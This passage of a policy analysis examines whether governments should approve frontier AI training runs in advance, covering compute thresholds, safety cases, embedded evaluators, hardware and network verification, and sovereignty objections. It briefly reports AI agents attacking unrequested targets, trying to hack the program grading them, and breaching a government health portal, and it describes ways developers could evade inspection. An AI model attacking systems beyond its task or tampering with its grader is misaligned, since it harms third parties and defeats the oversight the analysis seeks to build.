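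Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed the higher MIRI limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, by mid-2025. The MIRI draft would ban the frontier runs that Belfield would send to a regulator, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. Its approval procedure applies to the smaller runs that remain legal. According to Scholefield and colleagues, other proposals for international agreements set thresholds in between or lower, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

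The MIRI draft also uses an idea from the 1946 plan for nuclear energy, though perhaps not deliberately. Under the treaty, a developer that exceeds the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever its actual purpose. Inspectors would not have to prove intent. Under the 1946 plan, likewise, an unauthorised uranium mine would have been a violation in itself.

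### Safety cases for training

A regulator that can refuse a run needs a standard for doing so. One candidate is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear power plants already prepare safety cases. Belfield suggests that developers submit one before a frontier run. OpenAI said in September 2026 that developers should have to produce safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue.

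For a training run, the stated setting is the developer's own computers. The developer might claim that the model cannot cause serious harm outside the company during training, and support the claim in three ways:

- The model lacks the skills to cause such harm.
- Even with the skills, it has no route to the internet or to other important systems.
- If it found a route, staff would notice and stop the run in time.

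Reviewers can examine the second and third arguments before training begins, because these concern networks, permissions and staff. They can only estimate whether the first will hold, since the model does not exist yet. Yet Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect early safety cases to rest on tests showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Such cases suit a finished model better than a planned one.

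The arguments about containment can fail too. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened at his own company. These incidents support OpenAI's position on reinforcement learning, because a model that learns by acting may do damage before anyone considers releasing it.

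Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to show that it is safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the run would then continue if the regulator had to prove danger but stop if the developer had to prove safety.

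### Review during the run and changes to the plan

Approval at the start would be based on a plan, and developers often change their plans. Chips fail, a batch of data turns out to be faulty, or the model stops improving and engineers adjust how fast it learns. Reviewing every change causes delays, but reviewing none lets an applicant alter an innocent plan after it is approved. The dispute over reactor designs in 1960 raised the same problem.

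Under the MIRI draft, the technical body approves a set of small changes in advance, which the developer can make without asking but must report. The draft does not define "small". Restarting from a saved copy after a fault would be an obvious candidate. New consent would make sense if the developer wanted to use much more computation than it had declared, add a new kind of data, or connect the model to tools that can act outside the data centre. The IAEA's 1965 rules similarly required a new review before any significant modification to a nuclear plant.

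During the run, the technical body could request and test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If it found worrying capabilities or behaviour, it could order a pause in that run or in all runs of the same type. An unapproved run would have to stop once discovered and could resume only with the body's consent. Either the United States or China could veto the body's decisions, so one government could keep a run going that the technical staff wanted to pause.

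### What governments require now

No major jurisdiction has a general rule requiring companies to get consent before training a large model. Existing rules mostly concern providing information or releasing models.

The European Union's notification duty for models above 10²⁵ FLOP comes closest to a rule about training itself. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power applies to the European market, not to the training run.

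China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a company can train a very large model for internal use without doing either.

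In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before they started training it. A later California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Decoder describes both laws as transparency measures, and neither requires a company to get permission before training.

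These rules show that developers can operate under compute thresholds and reporting deadlines. They provide little evidence about approval, because no regulator has had to decide whether a particular frontier run was safe enough to begin.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development and proposed that every frontier company admit "embedded evaluators", outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's. He named METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts".

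An ordinary external test usually starts with a model that the company has chosen to share. An evaluator embedded in the company could see decisions made before that point, such as a change to the reinforcement learning tasks or a warning from the security team that managers ignored. This access could replace some of the paperwork in an approval procedure, because the evaluator would learn of a changed plan when the engineers discussed it. It would also help verify that a run matches its approval.

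Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and promised that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears*. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies, advocated similar steps.

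Under Amodei's September proposal, evaluators verify and report, but the company still decides whether to start or stop a run. In the terms used for nuclear and chemical plants, this is close review without a veto. Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those officials work for an authority that can give the bank orders.

Amodei's November essay calls for legislation that would require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it first uses the model internally, and when it releases it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Public authorities could stop training if a model posed an unacceptable risk or did not meet the safety standards for its level of capability. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay by Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft that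 must pass inspection before they enter service, as The Decoder reported. The November proposal extends government power from release to training, but a company would still not need approval before it started training.

Anthropic has also applied a test of this kind to itself, postponing pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It says it will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate in January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The article concedes that a share prospectus filed in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay probably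 happened, but an outside body with the power to refuse approval would have had to publish, or at least record, its reasons for ending it.

### Approving a model that does not exist yet

The main technical objection to approval in advance is that reviewers cannot know what the trained model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues, who favour strict limits, concede that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Belfield concedes it too, and uses computation as a stand-in for capabilities because people often learn of them only after training or even after release. Developers can forecast a model's average performance fairly well from smaller models, because performance tends to improve steadily with computation. A specific skill, such as finding a new way into a secure network, is much harder to forecast.

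Testing an existing model also gives incomplete evidence of its safety. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can change the result considerably, and that nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. The British government's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help anybody build a weapon. These tests therefore become less informative as models improve and more of them pass.

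One reply is that approval can come in stages. Reviewers would approve a limited amount of computation, test the result, and then decide on the next amount. They would judge only whether the next stage was safe enough to attempt, without having to predict the final model. This fits the economic argument for later control of mergers, that waiting is worthwhile when an authority will soon learn more and can still stop the project at low cost. A developer can stop a training run without losing progress by saving the model and continuing later, although idle chips cost money.

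If a training run used 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days and reviewers had to consent each time the total computation doubled, starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, they would act on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The first few reviews would come too close together to be useful, and earlier models trained with similar amounts of computation would already have shown roughly what to expect. Reviews on days 16, 32 and 64 would be more practical, though stopping the run for a week each time would extend it to 121 days. Reviewers could avoid most of this delay by testing a saved copy of the model while the run continued up to the next limit.

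One weakness in this example is that more than a third of the computation takes place after the last review. Tests of an unfinished model can also understate what the finished model will be able to do. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of pre-training, which improves the model noticeably, and post-training can bring out skills that the raw model did not display. A reassuring test on day 64 would therefore not rule out a dangerous model on day 100. Reviewers would need a safety margin, so they would stop some runs that would have been harmless.

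Whether staged consent is enough depends on how danger develops. If dangerous skills emerge gradually and leave signs, reviewers will have time to respond. Amodei's case for slowing down relies on something like this. He argues that current models offer an excellent chance to study what can go wrong, and that another year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in models so capable that people could not recover from a mistake, so they want to stop well before that point. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for what it is trying to build. No current test can settle this disagreement, and an approval body would have to take a side when it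 chose its safety margin.

### Post-training and computation in use

A single threshold works best if one large computation produces the model and little changes afterwards, but post-training makes this less true. If a rule counts only pre-training, a developer could stay just below the limit and then add a long period of reinforcement learning. If it counts each run separately, the developer could divide the work into several runs. SB 53 avoids both problems by adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original computation. But someone must then keep an accurate history of each model, even when it passes from one company to another.

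The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. This limit is aimed mainly at models that existed before the treaty, many of which are freely available on the internet. Nobody could collect every copy, but the treaty could stop people from improving them substantially.

The computation used to run a model is a bigger gap. Since 2024 developers have released models that work through a problem at length before they answer, and these models can do better on hard tasks when they use more computation. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter, so the model with 200 billion parameters would use about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens on a problem. A billion such problems would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the computation used to train the model. None of this would count towards a training threshold, because the model's parameters stay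 the same.

Developers can also use the computation spent running one model to train another, by having a strong model solve many problems and then training a smaller model on the solutions. The smaller model's training run may be far below the threshold, yet the model gains some of the larger one's skill. A reviewer who asked only about FLOP would miss this, but might notice it by also asking where the training data came from.

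Better methods weaken a fixed threshold further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 10²³ after two years to prevent the same capabilities. After a little over four years, it would reach 10²², the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval. This is why the draft also restricts research on better methods, a much more intrusive measure than reviewing training runs. Belfield instead wants his threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only a few of the largest runs. Regulators would then gradually stop reviewing smaller models with capabilities that had once required their consent.

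Some of the risk comes from how a company uses a finished model before releasing it, particularly to help build the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for this purpose, and let the responsible agency extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety and security work. Such a rule does not depend on how many FLOP the training took, but somebody has to decide which models count as much more capable and which work counts as safety research.

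## Checking that a training run matches what was approved

Once an overseer has approved a training run, it has to find out whether the developer keeps to the plan, and it may not have long to do so. The length of a run depends on the number of chips and their speed:

*length of run = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)*

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, lasts about 29 days. On 10,000 chips it lasts about 290 days. The table shows how likely an inspection is to fall within each run if the start date is unrelated to the inspection schedule.

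| Chips | Length of run | Quarterly inspection | Yearly inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 32% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 100% | 79% |

A developer that knows when inspectors will visit can improve on these odds by starting a 29-day run the day after a quarterly visit and finishing about two months before the next one. The calculation covers a single run at an assumed speed. Faster chips would leave inspectors less time, while breakdowns or a long period of post-training would leave them more.

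Occasional visits are therefore unlikely to meet the timing condition. Inspectors who arrive after the run can still establish what happened, but only if somebody kept reliable records during it. Many methods for verifying AI computation create, protect or test such records.

### Four questions about a run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, break the overseer's task into four questions:

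- Did the developer do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules, for example on data or safety tests?
- Did the same data centre also do work that the developer did not declare?
- Are there other large groups of chips that nobody has declared?

A developer that wants to cheat will target the check that the overseer is worst at carrying out, so the whole system is only about as strong as that check.

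The table lists the main methods. The last column shows how long each would take to put into practice, as estimated by Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume that governments strongly support the work and that the cheat may be a government with billions of dollars to spend.

| Method | What the overseer receives | What it can establish | What it may expose | Time needed |
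|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and counts | Owners, locations, serial numbers | Where the declared chips are | Size and location of data centres | Under 1 year |
| Power and network measurements | Meter readings, volume of traffic | Whether activity fits the declaration | Little about the model | Under 2 years |
| Records kept by secure hardware | Signed logs of code and data | What each chip did | Little if the hardware is secure | 2–5 years |
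| Re-computation of samples | Code, data and checkpoints, in a trusted facility | Whether the declared run took place | Nearly everything if the facility leaks | 1–5 years |
| Inspectors who read the code | Direct access to the developer's systems | Almost any property of the run | Nearly everything | No new technology |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Statements from staff | Any breach that staff know about | Whatever staff disclose | Under 1 year |

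The methods that are ready soonest either reveal little about the run or require the developer to trust people with its secrets. Much of the research aims to avoid this choice by letting an overseer check sensitive information without seeing it.

### Locating the chips

In the simplest system, owners register their chips, and inspectors visit each data centre to compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register. Cameras show whether anyone moves the chips between visits. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make them, according to Scher and Thiergart.

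Existing chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified hold only 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with legal powers should be able to find many more. Still, the 29-day run needs only 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world's stock.

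Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much power as 5,500 American homes use. Twenty such sites could together hold enough chips for a very large training run, and a determined government could probably accept the loss of efficiency from spreading the work across them.

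*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison with people who split a bank transfer into small parts to stay below a reporting limit. Banks can look for this pattern because the money passes through them. A company that rents computing power also leaves records with its suppliers, but one that uses its own chips needs no intermediary.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of the system to fail as the compute threshold falls. Monitoring known data centres becomes more expensive at lower thresholds but does not become impossible in the same way.

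Chips could also help report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply, which shows the farthest away the chip could be. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. If somebody extracted the key, another chip elsewhere could reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a government.

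### Power, network traffic and unexplained chip time

Training usually puts a different load on chips than running a finished model does, so a power meter can give some indication of what a data centre is doing. But a developer may be able to disguise training as ordinary use by making it about 20% less efficient, a loss that a government could easily tolerate.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make the measurements more reliable. Inspectors would briefly get access to the code, confirm that the chips were doing an approved job, and record the pattern of power and network use. They could then compare later readings with this pattern without seeing the code again, but would have to return whenever the developer introduced a new kind of job. Researchers have successfully classified computer workloads this way, but mostly in settings where nobody was trying to deceive them.

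A limit on network connections should be harder to get round. In a large training run, groups of chips process different data and constantly send one another their calculations of how the model should change. A group that runs a finished model only has to receive and send text. For Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 chips would exchange 131 gigabytes a second in training but only about 85 kilobytes a second in ordinary use.

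The ratio is about 1.5 million to one. Better training methods might reduce the data exchanged 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second, but a cap of 125 kilobytes a second would still slow training roughly a hundredfold. Inspectors could check the cap with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. Loading the model through such a connection would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow faster transfers from time to time. The cap might also rule out producing images and video. It suits data centres whose operators say they are not training models, but inspectors could not use it to check whether an approved run used the approved data.

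An overseer can also account for the chips' total computing capacity. If it can confirm how they spent most of their time, the capacity left over may be too small for a forbidden run. Over 90 days, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. To rule out a smaller run, the overseer has to account for a larger share of these operations.

| Run to rule out | Share of computation to account for |
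|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 68% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 97% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 99.7% |

The last row is the level above which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training. These chips could complete a run of that size in about seven hours, so even a small error in the accounts could conceal it. Honest accounts can also contain gaps, because chips often repeat operations to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an overseer would need to know how much repetition is normal to tell whether the extra computation went into another project.

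### Records from the hardware and repeated calculations

The most detailed records would come from the chips themselves. Some chips already have "secure boot", which is meant to ensure that they start only with approved software. That software could log which code and data the chip used and sign the log with the chip's secret key, so that any later change would be obvious. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let an overseer test a model without seeing the model or showing the developer the test. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology.

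Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features in 2024, on chips made by Intel and its rival AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. China and the United States would also each have reason to suspect a hidden weakness in chips designed in the other country.

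Separate recording devices would avoid some of these problems. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device for the point where a data centre's network connects to the outside world. The device computes a "hash" of all the data that passes through it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. The overseer keeps the hashes, while the developer keeps the data. If the overseer later asks for a record, the developer cannot substitute a false one, because its hash would not match.

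The device splits the light in the optical cables so that the developer can see exactly what the overseer receives. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. But the device covers only traffic that enters or leaves the data centre. It is meant to stop a developer from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building, and does not directly prevent the work itself. The site must also be physically monitored, because a second, hidden connection would defeat the device.

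Records still need testing, because a developer could invent a run that never happened. During training it saves checkpoints, and an overseer can pick two of them at random, repeat the computation between them and see whether the result matches. This takes far less computation than the whole run. Random sampling can detect even rare false records:

*probability of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of samples)*

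Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 samples have a 96% chance of including at least one. The calculation assumes that the test detects any false record it checks. But repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same numbers, so the overseer has to allow small differences, and a cheat could try to keep false results within that margin.

The repeated computation also has to run somewhere both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing facility in which the overseer supplies and guards the machines while the developer controls everything that leaves the building, so the developer can make sure that only a short answer gets out, such as whether the run complied. Such a facility could take years to set up, and Scher and Thiergart warn that both sides would have to rule out sabotage by any of the companies that contributed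 to its chips.

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that data-centre verification could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It describes a scheme that combines purpose-built hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026) proposes a system that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres, and invites specialists to point out mistakes in it.

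Practical tests will matter more than further designs. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to set up two servers, each with eight H100 chips, and let an independent team try to defeat the verification system. Lucid, which sells such technology, says it will not see the test plan in advance and the results will be published even if negative. The test should reveal basic flaws, but testing on 16 chips cannot establish how well the system would work on 100,000.

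### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors could answer most questions about a training run today by reading the code as it runs, but they would also learn some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site for a time and have limited contact with their home country, because the secrets might be out of date within months or a couple of years. An AI auditor could also do the inspection and have its memory erased afterwards, but both sides would first have to trust it.

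Staff may know things that no instrument records, such as why a manager changed the training data or ignored a failed test. Many people work on a frontier model; Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. An agreement could offer whistleblowers rewards, protection and regular private meetings with inspectors. Inspectors can also interview people who may not want to reveal anything, and look for inconsistencies in their accounts.

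These methods have a long history and make the technical ones harder to defeat, since anyone who tampers with a device or a log may need help from colleagues. Nobody knows how reliable they would be against a small, carefully chosen team in a country that punishes disclosure. They may also weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people will need to know what a run is for.

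### Data centres designed for inspection

Overseers could make later checks easier by helping to design data centres, much as the IAEA does through safeguards by design. Baker and colleagues suggest that overseers copy the Agency's practice of comparing a building with its plans during construction, which would help reveal rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips away from military sites and unrelated computing. Inspectors could then enter without seeing other secrets, and in an emergency somebody could cut the power without shutting down other services.

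Technicians can easily install cameras, power meters and network-edge recording devices in a working data centre. Traffic between individual chips is much harder to monitor, because the components that carry it may be proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Recording all of this traffic would require new versions of those components, so the overseer would have to reach the manufacturer before the data centre placed its order.

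Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to three years to develop a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure and add them to existing chips. They estimate that new chips with stronger built-in security would take two to five years, including the time to replace most older chips.

The largest cost figure is $120 billion, which Baker and colleagues calculate as the cost of replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each. If adding the security features at manufacture instead raised the price of each chip by 10%, a figure invented for this example, the same 4 million chips would cost an extra $12 billion. At the low end, Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. That estimate leaves out production and installation, so it cannot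 be compared directly with the cost of replacing chips.

An overseer that misses the design stage of a data centre may get another chance sooner than it would with a nuclear plant, because developers keep buying newer chips. Chips with a better design could make up much of the world's stock within a few years. Until then, the older chips can still carry out large runs, so the overseer has to watch them by other means.

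### Hardware that reports and hardware that needs permission

Hardware that only keeps records lets a forbidden run go ahead and gives the overseer evidence of it, perhaps weeks after the run has ended. Faster reporting helps, but other governments still have to persuade or force the developer to stop.

Other hardware would run only with permission. Under "offline licensing", a chip works for a fixed time or a fixed number of operations and then needs a new licence from a regulator. If 100,000 chips had one-week licences, a developer that broke the rules just after renewal could perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations before the chips stopped, about a quarter of the run in the example. A stricter version would require permission for every job. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include approval by an authority before training, and three include licences of this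 kind.

These controls could enforce an approval rule without anyone having to find the chips first, if nobody could remove them. But they depend on the same hardware security that Baker and colleagues consider inadequate today, and they would not affect older chips that lack them. They would also let whoever controls the licences shut down another country's computing during a dispute, and a thief or saboteur might gain the same power. Requiring several parties to agree before anyone can withhold a licence would reduce the risk of abuse.

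Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a few designated chips belonging to the developer or its government would issue the licences, and the overseer would monitor all communication with those chips. The overseer would therefore know about every licence but could not refuse one. This is a technical form of prior notification, and a government that would never let a rival switch off its data centres might accept it.

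### Which rules need a decision beforehand

Checks after a run work best for rules whose breach leaves lasting evidence and can still be corrected. An overseer with good records could confirm how much computation the developer used, whether it left out forbidden data, and whether it carried out the required tests. A developer that had skipped a test could still run it before using the model. These records depend on decisions made before the run, because somebody has to install the equipment and agree what the developer must keep.

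Other rules have to take effect before the run, including protection against theft and limits on what a model can access while it is learning to act. A ban on models above a certain size also has to be enforced before the run if the finished model would itself be dangerous, because an overseer who discovered the breach later would have to try to prove that no copy remained.

A safety case can contain rules of both kinds. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which an international body approves the case before development. Repeating calculations would then show whether the training followed the plan, and could also confirm some of the experiments the developer had cited in support. If the case relied on filters to block dangerous answers, overseers would have to ensure the model stayed in a few secure data centres where they could check that the filters were running. They could make these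 checks only after training, but the developer would need the security in place before the model existed.

Neither approach can rely on a fixed threshold indefinitely, because achieving a given capability takes less and less computation. Baker and colleagues therefore expect verification to cover only the most advanced models, giving governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

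## Sovereignty objections and the answers to them

Governments could reject international approval of training runs even if inspectors could reliably check the runs, because an approval rule makes a state wait for outsiders' consent before it starts a project on its own territory. People often use "sovereignty" for at least five different objections to this, some of which also apply to ordinary inspection.

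| Objection | Does it apply to inspection afterwards? | Does it apply to approval in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| A state may not hand over decisions on its own development | Hardly, since the state still decides what to build | Yes |
| Outsiders learn military and commercial secrets | Yes | Yes, and they learn them earlier |
| Rivals can use refusal or delay to hold a state back | A little, since inspections can disrupt work | Yes |
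| Leading states write rules that preserve their lead | Yes, if the rules exempt them | Yes, and the rules also decide who may build |
| The body answers to no electorate | A little, since inspectors mainly establish facts | Yes, since the body decides which risks to accept |

### What a state gives up when it signs a treaty

Soviet diplomats argued in the 1940s that an international authority would interfere in matters that belonged to each state. Many governments still object on these grounds to outside interference in their decisions on economic development. The NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and states without nuclear weapons often cite this right against new restrictions.

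The standard legal answer to sovereignty objections comes from a dispute over the *Wimbledon*, an English steamer chartered by a French company. In March 1921 Germany refused to let the ship through the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and its neutrality orders banned such cargoes. But the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. The refusal delayed the *Wimbledon* by thirteen days, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan took Germany to court.

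In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), Germany argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that it could not have signed away its rights as a neutral power, because they were an essential part of its sovereignty. The judges rejected this and ordered Germany to pay compensation. They accepted that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". They also pointed to the Suez and Panama canals, where states had accepted restrictions meant to be permanent.

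By this reasoning, a state that agreed to submit its training runs for approval would be exercising its sovereignty, not surrendering it. The comparison is imperfect because the judges were discussing a promise to perform or avoid "a particular act". Germany knew that it had promised to let ships through, but a state that accepts an approval rule does not know which future projects the body will refuse. Germany had also signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power, so its consent was barely free. The later legal article *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty* describes the court as having "managed to circumvent" the tension between sovereignty and international rules.

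The judges added that if a clause limiting sovereignty is unclear, courts should read it narrowly, but never against its plain words. The German judge, Schücking (1923), wrote in a separate opinion that a right of this kind over another state's territory should limit that state's sovereignty "as little as possible". An approval rule for AI would therefore have to spell out the power to refuse, because a state could argue that a general power to "oversee" training did not include it.

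Sovereignty lets any government decline to sign an agreement requiring approval in advance, but it is not a legal obstacle to such an agreement. It also gives other states a reason to want oversight. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported in October 2026 that Australia had said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Australia controls the portal but has no power to review how a company in another country trains its models.

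### Secrets that inspectors and reviewers would learn

Fear of exposing secrets can block an agreement that would benefit both sides. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse this with a model in which one state may arm in secret and another tries to detect it. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the first state keeps to the deal if:

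*chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying*

Suppose an attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 20% chance of success, which would be worth 20. The right-hand side is then 3. If the deal is worth 5 to the state, cheating must come to light at least 60% of the time. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone notices a successful programme, which covers 20 of the 60 percentage points. To provide the other 40, inspectors have to detect half of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. (These numbers are invented.)

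This minimum is the "transparency requirement". The "security requirement" sets a maximum, because inspectors must not learn so much that the state receiving their information would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. If inspections thorough enough to detect half the attempts would reveal that much, no level of inspection can satisfy both requirements. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

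Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They attribute this to fear for Saddam Hussein's survival, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning about his protection. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this conflict, though nobody can test that claim.

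Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, partly because the same factories could make civilian and military planes. Limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister described its depleted military stocks.

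In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The final treaty allowed less access. At one Soviet factory, inspectors used a sensor to check whether departing missiles were of the banned type without learning the technical details of permitted ones.

These three arms races are important cases because they account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. However, that figure does not measure how much of the spending resulted from the conflict between transparency and security.

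The problem is worse when a site holds secrets beyond the activity that inspectors are checking. For frontier AI, the code and data that reviewers would ask for are themselves secret. Approval in advance adds to the risk because reviewers would see a new method before its owner had used it, whereas an inspector who arrived a year later might learn only what competitors had already worked out.

A neutral inspectorate could in principle see everything and report only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate to be impartial and to keep spies out. Devices that check a single fact, like the missile sensor, require less trust. But it is easier to confirm the size of a training run with a device than to determine whether a new training method is safe, so this objection is harder to answer for approval than for inspection.

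### Refusal and delay by rivals

American holds on Iraqi contracts showed how one government can use a review procedure to delay another country's purchases for months. AI developers have even more reason to fear such delays because they compete on speed. President Trump claimed in September 2026 that the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If China could delay each new American model by three months without delaying its own, it would erase a one-year lead after four models.

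A treaty could take away any single government's veto and require reviewers to give reasons. This would prevent open obstruction, but reviewers could still delay the work by asking one plausible question after another. A reviewer who honestly wants to know where some training data came from asks the same question as one who wants to delay the work by a month. Of the five objections, this one counts most clearly against approval rather than inspection, because an inspector who asks too many questions usually can't stop the work.

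### Rules written by the states in the lead

Unequal rules existed long before AI. The NPT, for example, exempts five nuclear-armed states. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel" that lets some countries have material for nuclear energy and denies it to others that want weapons.

A compute threshold that stays fixed, or falls as methods improve, favours the leading companies, because a newcomer needs permission for a model that they trained years earlier without asking anyone. A threshold that rises with the largest runs, as Belfield proposes, mostly affects the leading companies. This is fairer to newcomers, but it stops covering older capabilities that may still be dangerous.

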